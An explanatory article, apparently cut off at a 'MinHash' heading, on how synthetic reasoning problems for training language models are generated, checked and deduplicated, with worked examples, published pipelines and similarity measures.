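# Synthetic Training Data for LLM Reasoning: Generating, Deduplicating and Checking Problems, and the Risk of Narrow Output

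## What synthetic reasoning data is, and what it would mean for it to be narrow

Synthetic reasoning data consists of problems and worked solutions, written wholly or partly by a language model, that are used to train language models. Most of the problems come from fields where a computer can check the answer, mainly school and competition mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, and parts of natural science. Developers use this data because current training methods use up checkable problems faster than people can write them. The risk is that a model that writes a hundred thousand problems may repeat a few hundred ideas in different forms, and a model trained on them may become good at solving problems based on those ideas and little else.

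A training example can be only partly synthetic. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an open project that builds reasoning datasets, compared questions that a model wrote from little or no source material, questions that a model extracted from existing text such as web pages, and questions that people wrote. A model wrote new answers to all of them, so even the human-written questions had synthetic solutions.

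### How a language model learns to reason

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. After "a farmer has", for example, the token "12" may get a probability of 0.04 and "purple" almost zero. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and it allows one prompt to produce many different texts. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

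Training changes the probabilities in stages of very different size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published all the data behind a family of open models. In pretraining, the model reads up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text and learns to give the actual next token a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to about 2.3 million prompts with finished answers, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last and uses only about 105,000 prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier set of open models and recipes, introduced it under that name.

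In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts rather than from solutions it is given to imitate. In the loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model samples a group of attempts at a question, a checker scores each one 1 or 0, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 checker uses an algebra program to compare the final answer with a stored one, and does not check the reasoning that led to it.

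The method needs so many problems because the model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) works through the arithmetic for a common RLVR algorithm, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If all sixteen attempts at a problem succeed, every reward equals the average of 1 and the model does not change. The model also does not change if all sixteen fail. The strength of the signal follows √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0.5 when the model solves a problem half the time, about 0.22 at 95 percent, and zero at 100 percent. In the paper's experiments, a small reasoning model solved 2,455 of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, on all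 128 attempts, and another 2,147 on more than 120.

Problems therefore become less useful as a model trains on them. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) found that only about a quarter of a pool of 136,000 problems still gave any signal to a model that had trained on it at length. Stronger models stopped improving sooner. A 4-billion-parameter model levelled off or got worse after about 300 training steps on a recipe that had kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving past 2,000. The obvious remedy is new problems, though Kim and colleagues gained about as much by restarting their model from the opening lines of its own rare mistakes as by adding an equal number of new, half-solvable problems. People struggle to write new problems at the level now required. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing a correct, fully explained answer to a question at the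 edge of expert ability takes deep knowledge and a lot of time, and that the result is in many cases still unreliable.

### One word problem on its way through a pipeline

Take an ordinary seed task, an existing example that serves as a pattern: "Maya buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" A pipeline puts it in a prompt and asks a model for a new problem of similar difficulty, a technique that an early pipeline called Self-Instruct made popular. The model that writes new problems is the generator. Say it returns two:

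- "Omar buys 6 pens at 2 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does he get?"
- "A tank holds 50 litres. A pump removes 9 litres a minute for 5 minutes. How much is left?"

The pipeline then checks for duplicates. Omar's problem shares most of its wording with Maya's, so a simple comparison of words catches it. To catch a problem with the same meaning but different wording, a pipeline can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5, point nearly the same way and score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0.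 Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. The pipeline discards a new problem if its similarity to an existing one is above some threshold.

The tank problem would probably survive deduplication, since it shares few words with the seed and concerns water instead of money. But the solver still multiplies two numbers and subtracts the product from a third. Whether it counts as a new problem depends on what the data is for. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by replacing names and numbers with placeholders before measuring similarity. It also labels each school mathematics problem by what the pupil must do, such as compute a value, construct a graph or find the mistake in someone's reasoning. Under that labelling, the Maya, Omar and tank problems are all the same type.

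A teacher, the model that writes solutions for training, then solves the problem: 9 × 5 = 45, and 50 − 45 = 5. It may solve the problem several times. If three solutions end in 5 and one ends in 205 because it subtracts before multiplying, a majority vote keeps 5. A second model or a short program can also check the answer. Agreement among samples from one teacher is weaker evidence than agreement with a program, since the samples can all contain the same mistake.

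The remaining data goes to the student, the model being trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's written steps. In RLVR, it gets only the question and makes its own attempts, and the checker compares the answer from each attempt with the stored 5.

CHIMERA gives the roles of generator, teacher and student to different models. GPT-5 lists topics and writes problems with answers on each topic, and both GPT-5 and o4-mini must accept each problem and answer. The teacher is the open model Qwen3-235B, because GPT-5's full reasoning is not available. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, is fine-tuned on problems the teacher solved correctly and trained with RLVR on some of those it missed. The dataset has 9,225 problems on 1,179 topics. Other pipelines give several roles to one model, and some use the same model for all three.

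### Why likely ideas come back

Suppose a generator, asked for a word problem, produces one about shopping with probability 0.3 and one about tides with probability 0.0001. A thousand requests will produce about 300 shopping problems, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of any about tides. Ten thousand requests will produce about 3,000 shopping problems and, on average, one about tides. Even when sampling works correctly, generating more problems is by itself a slow way to reach rare ideas, because most of the additional problems will be about common ones.

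A model can favor some answers far more than any sensible view of the options would justify. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso when asked to name a random city in the world. They measure this concentration by the effective number of outputs, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. Four equally probable answers have an effective number of 4. If one answer has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the effective number falls to about 1.2, although all four remain possible.

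The standard setting for this is temperature. Raising it flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 2, options with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 move to about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. That would be harmless with three good options, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found across 14 models that good continuations are scattered among bad ones far down the ranking. Flattening makes both more likely, and much of the freed probability goes to nonsense before the rare good options become likely. Excluding the low-ranked tokens removes the nonsense but also many good options. The losses multiply from token to token, which matters for a word problem because one wrong figure can make it unsolvable.

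Models' tendency to repeat themselves is usually called mode collapse, but it is poor evidence of what they can write. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports on about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but for especially unusual prompts their variety approached that of human poets. So the prompt may affect variety more than the temperature does, and CHIMERA's list of topics is an attempt to increase variety through the prompt.

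### Narrow in which sense

"Narrow" can describe the set of training problems, the student model's accuracy on tests unlike its training data, or the range of answers the student gives. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these meanings, but many arguments about synthetic data conflate them.

Narrow problems, uniform solutions and poor results on unfamiliar tests can occur separately. If a student trains only on ten thousand problems like Maya's, its training set is about as narrow as a set can be. It may still learn to write down each step and check it, which could raise its score on an unfamiliar test about timetables. In this example, though, it works out change the same way every time, by multiplying and subtracting, and never by counting up from the price to the amount paid. If the ten thousand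 problems instead come from fifty branches of mathematics, each with one solution from one teacher in one style, the problems are varied but the student's solutions may be as uniform as before. There is no way to tell from this how it would do on the timetable test.

Published results differ on the value of diverse training data. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that diversity is essential for performance on out-of-distribution tests, whose questions differ in kind from the training data. Guha and colleagues got higher average benchmark scores from one or two good sources of questions than from a mixture of eight or sixteen. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because a single source can contain varied questions and a benchmark average does not specifically measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

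How unfamiliar a test is takes some care to establish. For one part of the Olmo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 MATH training examples. In a short trial run on those problems, mixed half and half with web text, a model gained 13.2 points on the MATH test and 13.9 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The MATH test is a close relative of the seeds. GSM8K is more distant, but it is still short-answer mathematics, and neither gain says much about, for instance, chemistry. (Both figures compare the model with itself before the run, so the web text may account for some of the gain.)

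Accuracy does not measure variety in the student's answers. A model with one method for a problem and a model with five score the same if both always reach the right number. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore counts distinct solution strategies. On 20 problems, several leading models together found 144 strategies in one run, 167 after two runs and 177 after three. The best single model recovered 39 of the 55 strategies in a human reference set. Training on one solution per problem leaves out many valid methods, and *PRISM* (2026) warns that adding more solutions does not help if training still leads the model to answer in one dominant way.

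### Two expectations

On one view, a model can only return what it already holds. Its problems are samples from its own distribution, so the ideas that it rarely produces will be missing from the data, and a filter can only take more away. Information theory has a result of this shape, the data processing inequality: no computation on data can add information about where the data came from. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to a model that trains on its own output. Write X for the task, Zₜ for the model after t rounds, and I(X; Zₜ) for the information that the model carries about the task. With nothing from outside,

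I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

In theory the model can at best stay as good as it was, but in practice finite samples and imperfect training make it slightly worse each round. This gradual decline is called model collapse.

On the other view, generation plus checking can add something new, and the same mathematics allows for it. If a signal S from outside the model helps to decide what the model learns from, the ceiling rises:

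I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The added term is the information about the task that the signal provides and the model doesn't already have. The signal can be a program that runs code against tests or, according to Li and colleagues, a fixed teacher. In their account, random sampling produces varied candidates and the signal determines which ones are selected, and neither would be enough alone. The formula gives an upper bound, so improvement is possible but not guaranteed.

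Whether a check adds information therefore depends on where it comes from. If a student answers the tank problem with 5 on six attempts and 205 on four, a program that computes 50 − 9 × 5 adds information from outside the student. A majority vote over the student's attempts also picks 5, but by the inequality it adds no information, because it uses only what the student produced.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, would dispute the last step. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows every consequence of the rules of arithmetic. A real model has limited power, and they argue that computation can create information that such a learner could not extract before. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games using only the rules and games against itself. On this account,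 even the vote could teach the student something, since the student can use the result of ten attempts to get better at answering in one. Finzi and colleagues caution that their measure captures how much structure a learner takes from data, and does not guarantee that the structure helps on any particular new task.

Whether RLVR takes models beyond what pretraining gave them was still in dispute in November 2026, when *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offered an explanation for the conflicting published results. A checker can only reward attempts the model makes, and a pipeline can only keep problems the generator writes, so training may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. But training also shifts the probabilities, so an attempt too rare to appear in one round may appear in a later one.

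## How models are prompted to invent problems: the published pipelines

A model given the same prompt every time keeps producing its most likely ideas, so developers vary the prompt. The published pipelines differ mainly in what they put in it: existing problems, a subject, a source text, a plan for building a question, or almost nothing. The model makes its usual choices about anything the prompt leaves open.

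### The Self-Instruct loop

Most later pipelines descend from *Self-Instruct*, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023) developed to teach GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to follow instructions. GPT-3 had only been pretrained and usually answered requests with irrelevant, repetitive text. The researchers wanted tasks of every kind, from sorting a list to turning down a job offer by email, and mathematics was only one kind among many.

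1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. These formed the starting pool.
2. For each request, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier. It listed them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ended the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continued the list. The program cut the text off at number 16, so one request could produce up to seven new tasks.
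3. GPT-3 wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction.
4. The program discarded instructions that shared too much wording with one already in the pool, along with malformed ones and ones about images or graphs.
5. The remaining tasks joined the pool, where the program could draw them as examples for later requests.

In the third step, Wang and colleagues found a small case of mode collapse. When GPT-3 invented sentences for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct ones. For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they therefore had the model list the answers first and then write an input for each. Many later pipelines also fix in advance whatever the generator would otherwise vary too little.

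The six-to-two split keeps human-written tasks in the majority in every prompt, however large the pool grows. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six tasks from 175, but all the prompts draw on the same 175 tasks, so the number of possible prompts is a poor measure of how many different ideas they contain.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples for about 600 dollars. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58 percent, and every part of the example was valid in 54 percent.

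Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a test of 119 unfamiliar language tasks, scored by how much of an answer's wording matches a reference. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Much of the gain may have come from learning to give an answer and stop, which the original GPT-3 often failed to do. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that improvement on this test levelled off after some hundreds of instructions. On a second test, in which people graded answers to 252 practical tasks, improvement nearly levelled off after 16,000. Having a stronger model rewrite the outputs for the same instructions improved the result by another 10 percent, more than the last 36,000 instructions did. The researchers also expected most of the benefit to be on kinds of task already common in GPT-3's pretraining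 text.

### Rewriting a problem to make it harder

People write few hard tasks, and a generator that imitates easy seeds produces more easy ones. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite existing tasks step by step, a method they call Evol-Instruct. They started with the 52,000 tasks in Alpaca, a Stanford dataset generated from 175 seed tasks with the Self-Instruct method. In each round, ChatGPT applied one of six operations, chosen at random, to each task. Five make the task harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific, requiring more reasoning steps or complicating the input, for example with a data file. The sixth produces a new task in the same domain that is "even more rare" than the original.

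The prompt for adding a constraint instructs the model to make the task "a bit harder" with one more requirement, using no more than 10 to 20 extra words and keeping the task reasonable for a person to answer. Maya's problem might become "Maya buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each, with the third at half price, and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" The answer goes from 8 to 10, and the solution gains a step. Xu and colleagues keep the steps small because they expect a dataset full of extremely complex tasks to generalize poorly. If a rewrite fails, for example because ChatGPT judges that the new task adds nothing or answers it with a short apology, the old task goes back into the pool for another attempt.

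Four rounds of Evol-Instruct produced about 250,000 tasks. Five of the six operations keep a task's subject, so a starting task has a 48 percent chance, (5/6)⁴, of keeping its subject through all four rounds. The method therefore adds much more difficulty than breadth.

Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of these tasks and compared it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. Human judges gave the new model a win rate 12.4 points higher on the researchers' own test of 218 instructions, and 3.8 points higher on the test that Vicuna's developers had used. The researchers designed their test to include more difficult instructions, so it suited a model trained on tasks that had been made harder.

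### Supplying a subject

A pipeline can also tell the generator what to write about without showing it existing problems, for example by describing a person. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) collected a billion short descriptions of people from web data. They suggest that a model has learned what many kinds of people know, and that describing one of them leads it to draw on that person's knowledge. A prompt might be "Write a maths problem that a harbour pilot would meet at work." This makes tides a likely subject, whereas they came up once in ten thousand requests in the earlier example. The Decoder reports that the researchers used personas to generate 1.07 million maths problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 64.9 percent on the MATH test.

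A persona mainly changes the setting of a problem. The harbour pilot's problem may be about the depth of water under a ship, and a baker's may be about the flour left in a sack, but both may need the same calculation as Maya's problem. A billion personas could in principle produce a billion settings for far fewer mathematical ideas.

A topic list controls the mathematics more directly. To make the one for CHIMERA, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 each of eight broad subjects, such as physics, and asked for specific fields of study within it, as diverse as possible. The next prompt opens with "Given a topic, generate a new problem that falls under this topic" and requires PhD-level difficulty and a single answer that is easy to verify. The pipeline generates problems for each listed topic, whether common or rare, and the final dataset averages about eight problems per topic.

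The list also came from a model, however, and it has the repetition typical of model output. Its mathematics section includes both "Association schemes and distance-regular graphs" and "Distance-regular graphs and association schemes". It has one entry for Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, and two more for Hodge theory with a qualification. Entries range from whole fields such as "Algebra" to narrow specialties, and "Emerging directions" is hardly a topic. Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, but evidently not entries that named the same thing in a different order, so the number of distinct topics is somewhat below the 1,179 they report. They sampled the list several times for mathematics, which accounts for 48.3 percent of the problems.

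Zhu and colleagues also compared the problems with ones written by experts. They took 200 problems, half mathematics and half physics, from each of three sources: Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions; the problems GPT-5 wrote for CHIMERA; and problems Gemini 3 Pro wrote on the same topics. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the problems in groups of three, one from each source, with the sources hidden. The ranking criteria were clarity, whether the problem was well posed, and depth of reasoning. First place earned 3 points and last place 1.

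| Source of problems | Average from o4-mini | Average from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.20 | 2.18 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini put the human-written problem last in at least 86 percent of the sets. Part of this margin probably comes from the design. The GPT-5 problems came from the finished dataset, so o4-mini had already accepted them all as clear and correct during filtering. Both judges also belong to the same model families as the generators, and models may favor the fully specified style typical of model-written problems. The ranking is fair evidence that synthetic problems can look clear and well posed to a model. It doesn't measure variety, because the judges saw only one problem from each source at a time and could not have detected repetition across sets.

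A pipeline can take its subjects from existing documents instead of having a model invent them. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes web text from two public pretraining collections and processes it with a single long prompt to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The model scores each document for completeness, technical depth, correctness and reasoning. If the scores are high enough, it turns the problem under discussion into a self-contained exam question, keeping the original details and notation where possible. It also writes a reference answer if the document contains one, which was the case for about 82 percent of the 2.8 million questions.

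Some of the resulting questions are odd in the way real questions are. One asks roughly how many grapes go into a bottle of wine, and another how a man living abroad could sue a Californian company over a faulty phone app. A generator asked for "a reasoning problem" would rarely produce either. But the model still decides what to ask about each document, and it can leave out information the solver needs. In one published example, there are five cards and a rule linking vowels to odd numbers, and the solver must find the fewest cards to turn over to test the rule. The question doesn't include what the cards show, so it has no definite answer. Another example is a school exercise about the speed of a boat, although the scoring was meant to favor graduate-level material. The same Llama model rated 98 percent of the questions as high quality.

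### Reusing the design of a question

In *DESIGNER*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take the subject of a question from a document and its structure from an existing exam question. They argue that questions drawn from documents often test only whether the reader can recall a fact, and that methods that begin with seed problems cannot get far beyond the seeds and the model's own biases.

One published pipeline started with a private bank of more than 150 million questions. It grouped similar questions and sampled from every group, favoring hard ones, to select 132,409. For each question, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the steps its author might have followed and wrote them as a flowchart, leaving out the question's specific details. Removing close repeats left 125,328 of these design patterns. One pattern from medicine starts with a disease and its characteristic signs. It then spreads the clues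 over the patient's history, scans and tissue samples, so that the solver has to combine them, and adds tempting wrong diagnoses along with details that rule them out.

To write a question, the pipeline compares embeddings to find the five patterns that best suit a passage from a book or web page. DeepSeek-R1 then receives the passage and the patterns, with instructions to choose the most suitable pattern and follow it strictly to write a graduate-level question that a reader can answer without the passage. The pipeline produced about 4.7 million questions in 75 disciplines. GPT-5.1 examined a sample of 10,000 and found that 85 percent followed their pattern.

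The method widens the range of subjects more than the range of reasoning. For example, Maya's problem, without its particulars, gives a rate, a count and a starting amount, and asks what is left. Applying that pattern to a passage about water pumps produces the tank problem. Liu and colleagues want this kind of transfer because it carries a good line of reasoning into fields that have few exam questions. Each pattern is used for about 37 questions on average.

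They also tested whether the patterns helped by giving the generator five complete exam questions instead of the five patterns and having it imitate the most suitable one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student model on each set of generated questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With about 304,000 training questions, students scored 60.4 percent using the pattern-based set and 58.9 percent using the imitation set, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the test. With 3.04 million, the scores were 69.4 and 64.1 percent. Imitations may stay closer to the original question, which would matter more as the dataset grows, but the experiment measured only the students' scores, not the variety of the two question sets.

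### Fourteen million problems from 91 concepts

Combining concepts is the easiest way to get many different prompts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an open model with 120 billion parameters and several synthetic datasets used in its pretraining. For one dataset, NVIDIA took a list of thousands of programming concepts, picked out those that occur in HumanEval, a standard test of short Python problems, and removed duplicates, which left 91. It then gave GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, up to four concepts at a time and asked for Python problems that test them. Such a prompt might read: "Write a Python problem that tests string slicing, counting and sorting. Give the function a descriptive name and explain the task in its opening comment."

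The number of ways to choose k concepts from 91 is 91! / (k!(91 − k)!), which gives:

| Concepts in the set | Number of possible sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 2 | 4,095 |
| 3 | 121,485 |
| 4 | 2,672,670 |
| Total | 2,798,341 |

At five problems per set, the maximum, the 2,798,341 possible sets would yield 13,991,705 problems. NVIDIA reports about 14 million, which suggests that the company used nearly every possible set and got close to five problems from each.

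How much of this variety is real depends on how the generator combined the concepts. At one extreme, every combination leads to a new idea. Sorting a list and then searching it by repeated halving is a different exercise from doing either alone, because the search works only if the list is sorted. At the other extreme, the generator sets the concepts side by side, as in a function that reverses a word and also adds up some numbers, and the 14 million problems only practice the same 91 skills in different groupings. Repetition is more likely, because each concept belongs to 121,576 of the sets and so appears in about 608,000 problems, and each pair of concepts appears together in about 20,000. Four-concept sets make up 95.5 percent of the total, so almost all the apparent variety comes from adding a fourth concept to combinations of three. The five problems for each set also share the same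 specification.

With the same effort, NVIDIA could have used a list of 2,000 concepts, about twenty times as many, and generated five problems for each of the 1,999,000 possible pairs. That would give about 10 million problems, with each concept appearing in only about 10,000 of them and in fewer combinations than in the actual dataset.

A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote five solutions for each problem, and NVIDIA stopped after about 23 million problem-solution pairs. At five solutions per problem, those pairs would cover only about 4.6 million of the 14 million problems. Cleaning left about 15 million pairs. The cleaning steps that NVIDIA lists deal with unwanted imports, altered problem statements and invalid Python code, and none of them compares the problems with one another.

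Taking the concepts from HumanEval steers millions of training problems towards the skills HumanEval tests, even though the list of concepts doesn't reveal the answers to its questions. A higher HumanEval score after this training would therefore be weak evidence of better programming in general. A test built around concepts outside the list of 91 would be much more informative.

### Asking for almost nothing

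NVIDIA also tried minimal prompts, such as "Write a function" or "Write a coding problem and solution for a student to solve", sometimes adding a difficulty level. GPT-OSS 120B and the base version of Qwen3-235B generated the problems, and GPT-OSS 120B then rewrote them to cover unusual inputs, add tests and vary the format. Although the prompts didn't restrict the subject, the output had a high rate of duplicates, and filtering them out left a small dataset of 0.2 billion tokens.

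Developers of large models use several of these methods together. For economics questions, NVIDIA paired topics with technical terms from a prepared list, such as hypothesis testing with "Type I error", and had a model write several questions for each pair. It then used those questions as examples for generating new ones. For formal logic problems, it put random personas, letters and logical symbols into the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, it asked for questions closely related to existing ones, as the Omar problem is to Maya's.

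### What the reported scores can establish

A report on a pipeline can show that the method works at all, what it costs and how much of the data survives filtering. Zhu and colleagues spent about 2,000 dollars on calls to commercial models for CHIMERA, not counting compute for the open teacher model and for training. NVIDIA kept roughly 15 million of its 23 million problem-solution pairs. A report can also give the score of a model trained on the data, but that score reflects the combined effect of the subjects, the wording and difficulty of the problems, the teacher's solutions, the filters, the amount of data and the student model.

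The CHIMERA results show that a plain comparison of datasets can mislead. The student scored 65.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond before training and 70.1 after training on CHIMERA. After fine-tuning on an earlier OpenThoughts dataset of 114,000 problems, it scored 41.9, about 28 points lower than with CHIMERA. Zhu and colleagues then drew a sample of OpenThoughts problems the same size as CHIMERA and had CHIMERA's teacher write new solutions for them. The student trained on that sample scored 67.1, so about 25 of the 28 points had to do with the solutions and the amount of data. Over seven tests, training on CHIMERA gave scores an average of 2.5 points higher than training on the sample. This is reasonable evidence that CHIMERA's problems suit this student better, but it leaves open whether the topic list, the demand for PhD-level difficulty or the filtering was responsible.

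NVIDIA reports score changes for some of its datasets separately, which is more than many developers do. It repeated the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining for a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, with the problems from near-empty prompts added. Scores on HumanEval and two other programming tests rose by 1 to 2 points. In a similar run, multiple-choice questions made up about 1 percent of the last 100 billion tokens:

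| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.22 | 77.51 |
| MATH, hardest level | 78.55 | 79.05 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The largest change is on AIME 2024, where the score rose from 53.3 to 56.7 percent, but the competition had only 30 problems, so this is one more problem solved. The other changes are half a point or less. These runs suggest that a small amount of synthetic data late in pretraining does no harm and may help a little. They don't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the solutions and the rewriting. NVIDIA gives no separate score change for the 14 million concept problems.

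Less is public about how problems are generated for the strongest models. Wang and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies kept the data behind their instruction-following models private, and the leading closed laboratories still publish little about their methods. The detailed evidence comes from developers who release their methods or data. Most of their experiments use student models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over to better models. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two student models of the same size on CHIMERA, the average score over the seven tests rose by 3.0 points for Qwen3-4B and by 0.7 for the newer and stronger Qwen3.5-4B.

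## How duplicate problems are found and removed

Generators repeat themselves, so most pipelines compare each new problem with earlier ones and discard those that come too close. The comparison can be as simple as looking for identical text, or as elaborate as asking a model whether two problems are really the same. Three problems show what each method finds:

- The original: "A farmer keeps chickens and rabbits. They have 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?"
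- A copy with changed numbers: "A farmer keeps chickens and rabbits. They have 50 heads and 140 legs. How many rabbits are there?"
- A car park problem: "A car park holds motorcycles and cars. There are 35 vehicles with 94 wheels in total. How many are cars?"

With c chickens and r rabbits, the original gives c + r = 35 and 2c + 4r = 94, so r = 12. The copy changes the totals to 50 and 140, so r = 20, but it is a near-duplicate because it shares most of its wording with the original. The car park problem has the same equations as the original, with motorcycles in place of chickens and cars in place of rabbits. Like the earlier tank problem, it repeats only the mathematics, and a student may still learn something from recognizing the same equations in a new setting.

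### Identical text

Exact hashing, the most literal method, finds problems whose text is identical. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. A program computes the code for each new problem and looks it up in a table of earlier codes, which takes a single pass through the data. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce 184.9 billion web documents to 41.4 billion.

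One changed character produces a different code, so exact hashing misses both the copy and the car park problem, but it almost never removes a problem wrongly. Developers can catch more duplicates by cleaning the text first. If a program replaces every number with a placeholder, as Tan and colleagues did before measuring similarity, the original and the copy become identical. But the placeholder can also hide an important difference. With 93 legs instead of 94, the puzzle has no solution, because every animal in it has an even number of legs.

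Developers also have to decide which text to hash. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source library that hashes the question and answer together for supervised fine-tuning data, so one problem with five different solutions counts as five items. *Self-Instruct* instead discarded examples that had the same input but different outputs.

### Shared words in the same order

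ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share by finding their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L / (m + n), which runs from 0 to 1.

The original and the copy have 18 words each and differ only in the two numbers, so L is 16 and the score is 32/36, or 0.89. The car park problem has 20 words, and its longest common subsequence with the original is "a, and, 35, 94, how, many, are", so L is 7 and the score is 14/38, or 0.37. *Self-Instruct* added a new instruction to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there. This rule would remove the copy and keep the car park problem.

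The rule can also remove problems that are different, especially short ones that share a format. "Find the area of a circle with radius 5" and "Find the volume of a sphere with radius 5" share seven of their nine words and score 0.78, although they need different formulas.

Comparing every pair of problems with ROUGE-L takes much more computation as a dataset grows. To find the longest shared subsequence, a program fills in a table with one cell for every pairing of a word from one text with a word from the other, or 324 cells for the original and the copy. The final *Self-Instruct* dataset has 52,445 instructions, which average 16 words. They form about 1.4 billion pairs, and comparing them all would take some 350 billion cells. *NaturalReasoning* has 2.8 million questions, which average 55 words. They form 3.9 trillion pairs and would take about 12 quadrillion cells.

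### Shared fragments

Jaccard similarity ignores the order of the fragments. A program breaks each text into a set of small units and divides the number of units the two sets share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The units can be single words or n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. With single words, the original and the copy share 14 of their 18 distinct words and score 0.78. The original and the car park problem share 8 of their 26 and score 0.31.

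Longer units make the measure stricter. Leskovec (2025) notes in a Stanford course that changing a word affects only the n-grams near it, but in an 18-word problem those can be a large share of the total. Changing two numbers alters 6 of the original's 16 three-word runs and lowers the copy's score to 10/22, or 0.45.

Yuan and colleagues compared questions at the word level with a cut-off of 0.55 to remove questions that posed the same reasoning task in different wording. That cut-off removes the copy if the comparison uses single words but keeps it if the comparison uses three-word runs. CuratorKIT uses three-character runs and a default cut-off of 0.85. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, gives a cut-off of 0.95 on seven-character runs for its reinforcement learning tasks. The scores below compare each problem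 with the original.

| Measure | Cut-off | Copy with changed numbers | Car park problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Jaccard, single words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Jaccard, three-word runs | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Jaccard, three-character runs | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard, seven-character runs | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Only the first two rows remove the copy, and no row removes the car park problem. Length also matters, because a strict cut-off removes a renumbered long problem but keeps a renumbered short one. If the same two numbers changed in a problem of 1,000 characters, the seven-character score would be about 0.97, enough for removal at a cut-off of 0.95.

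### MinHash

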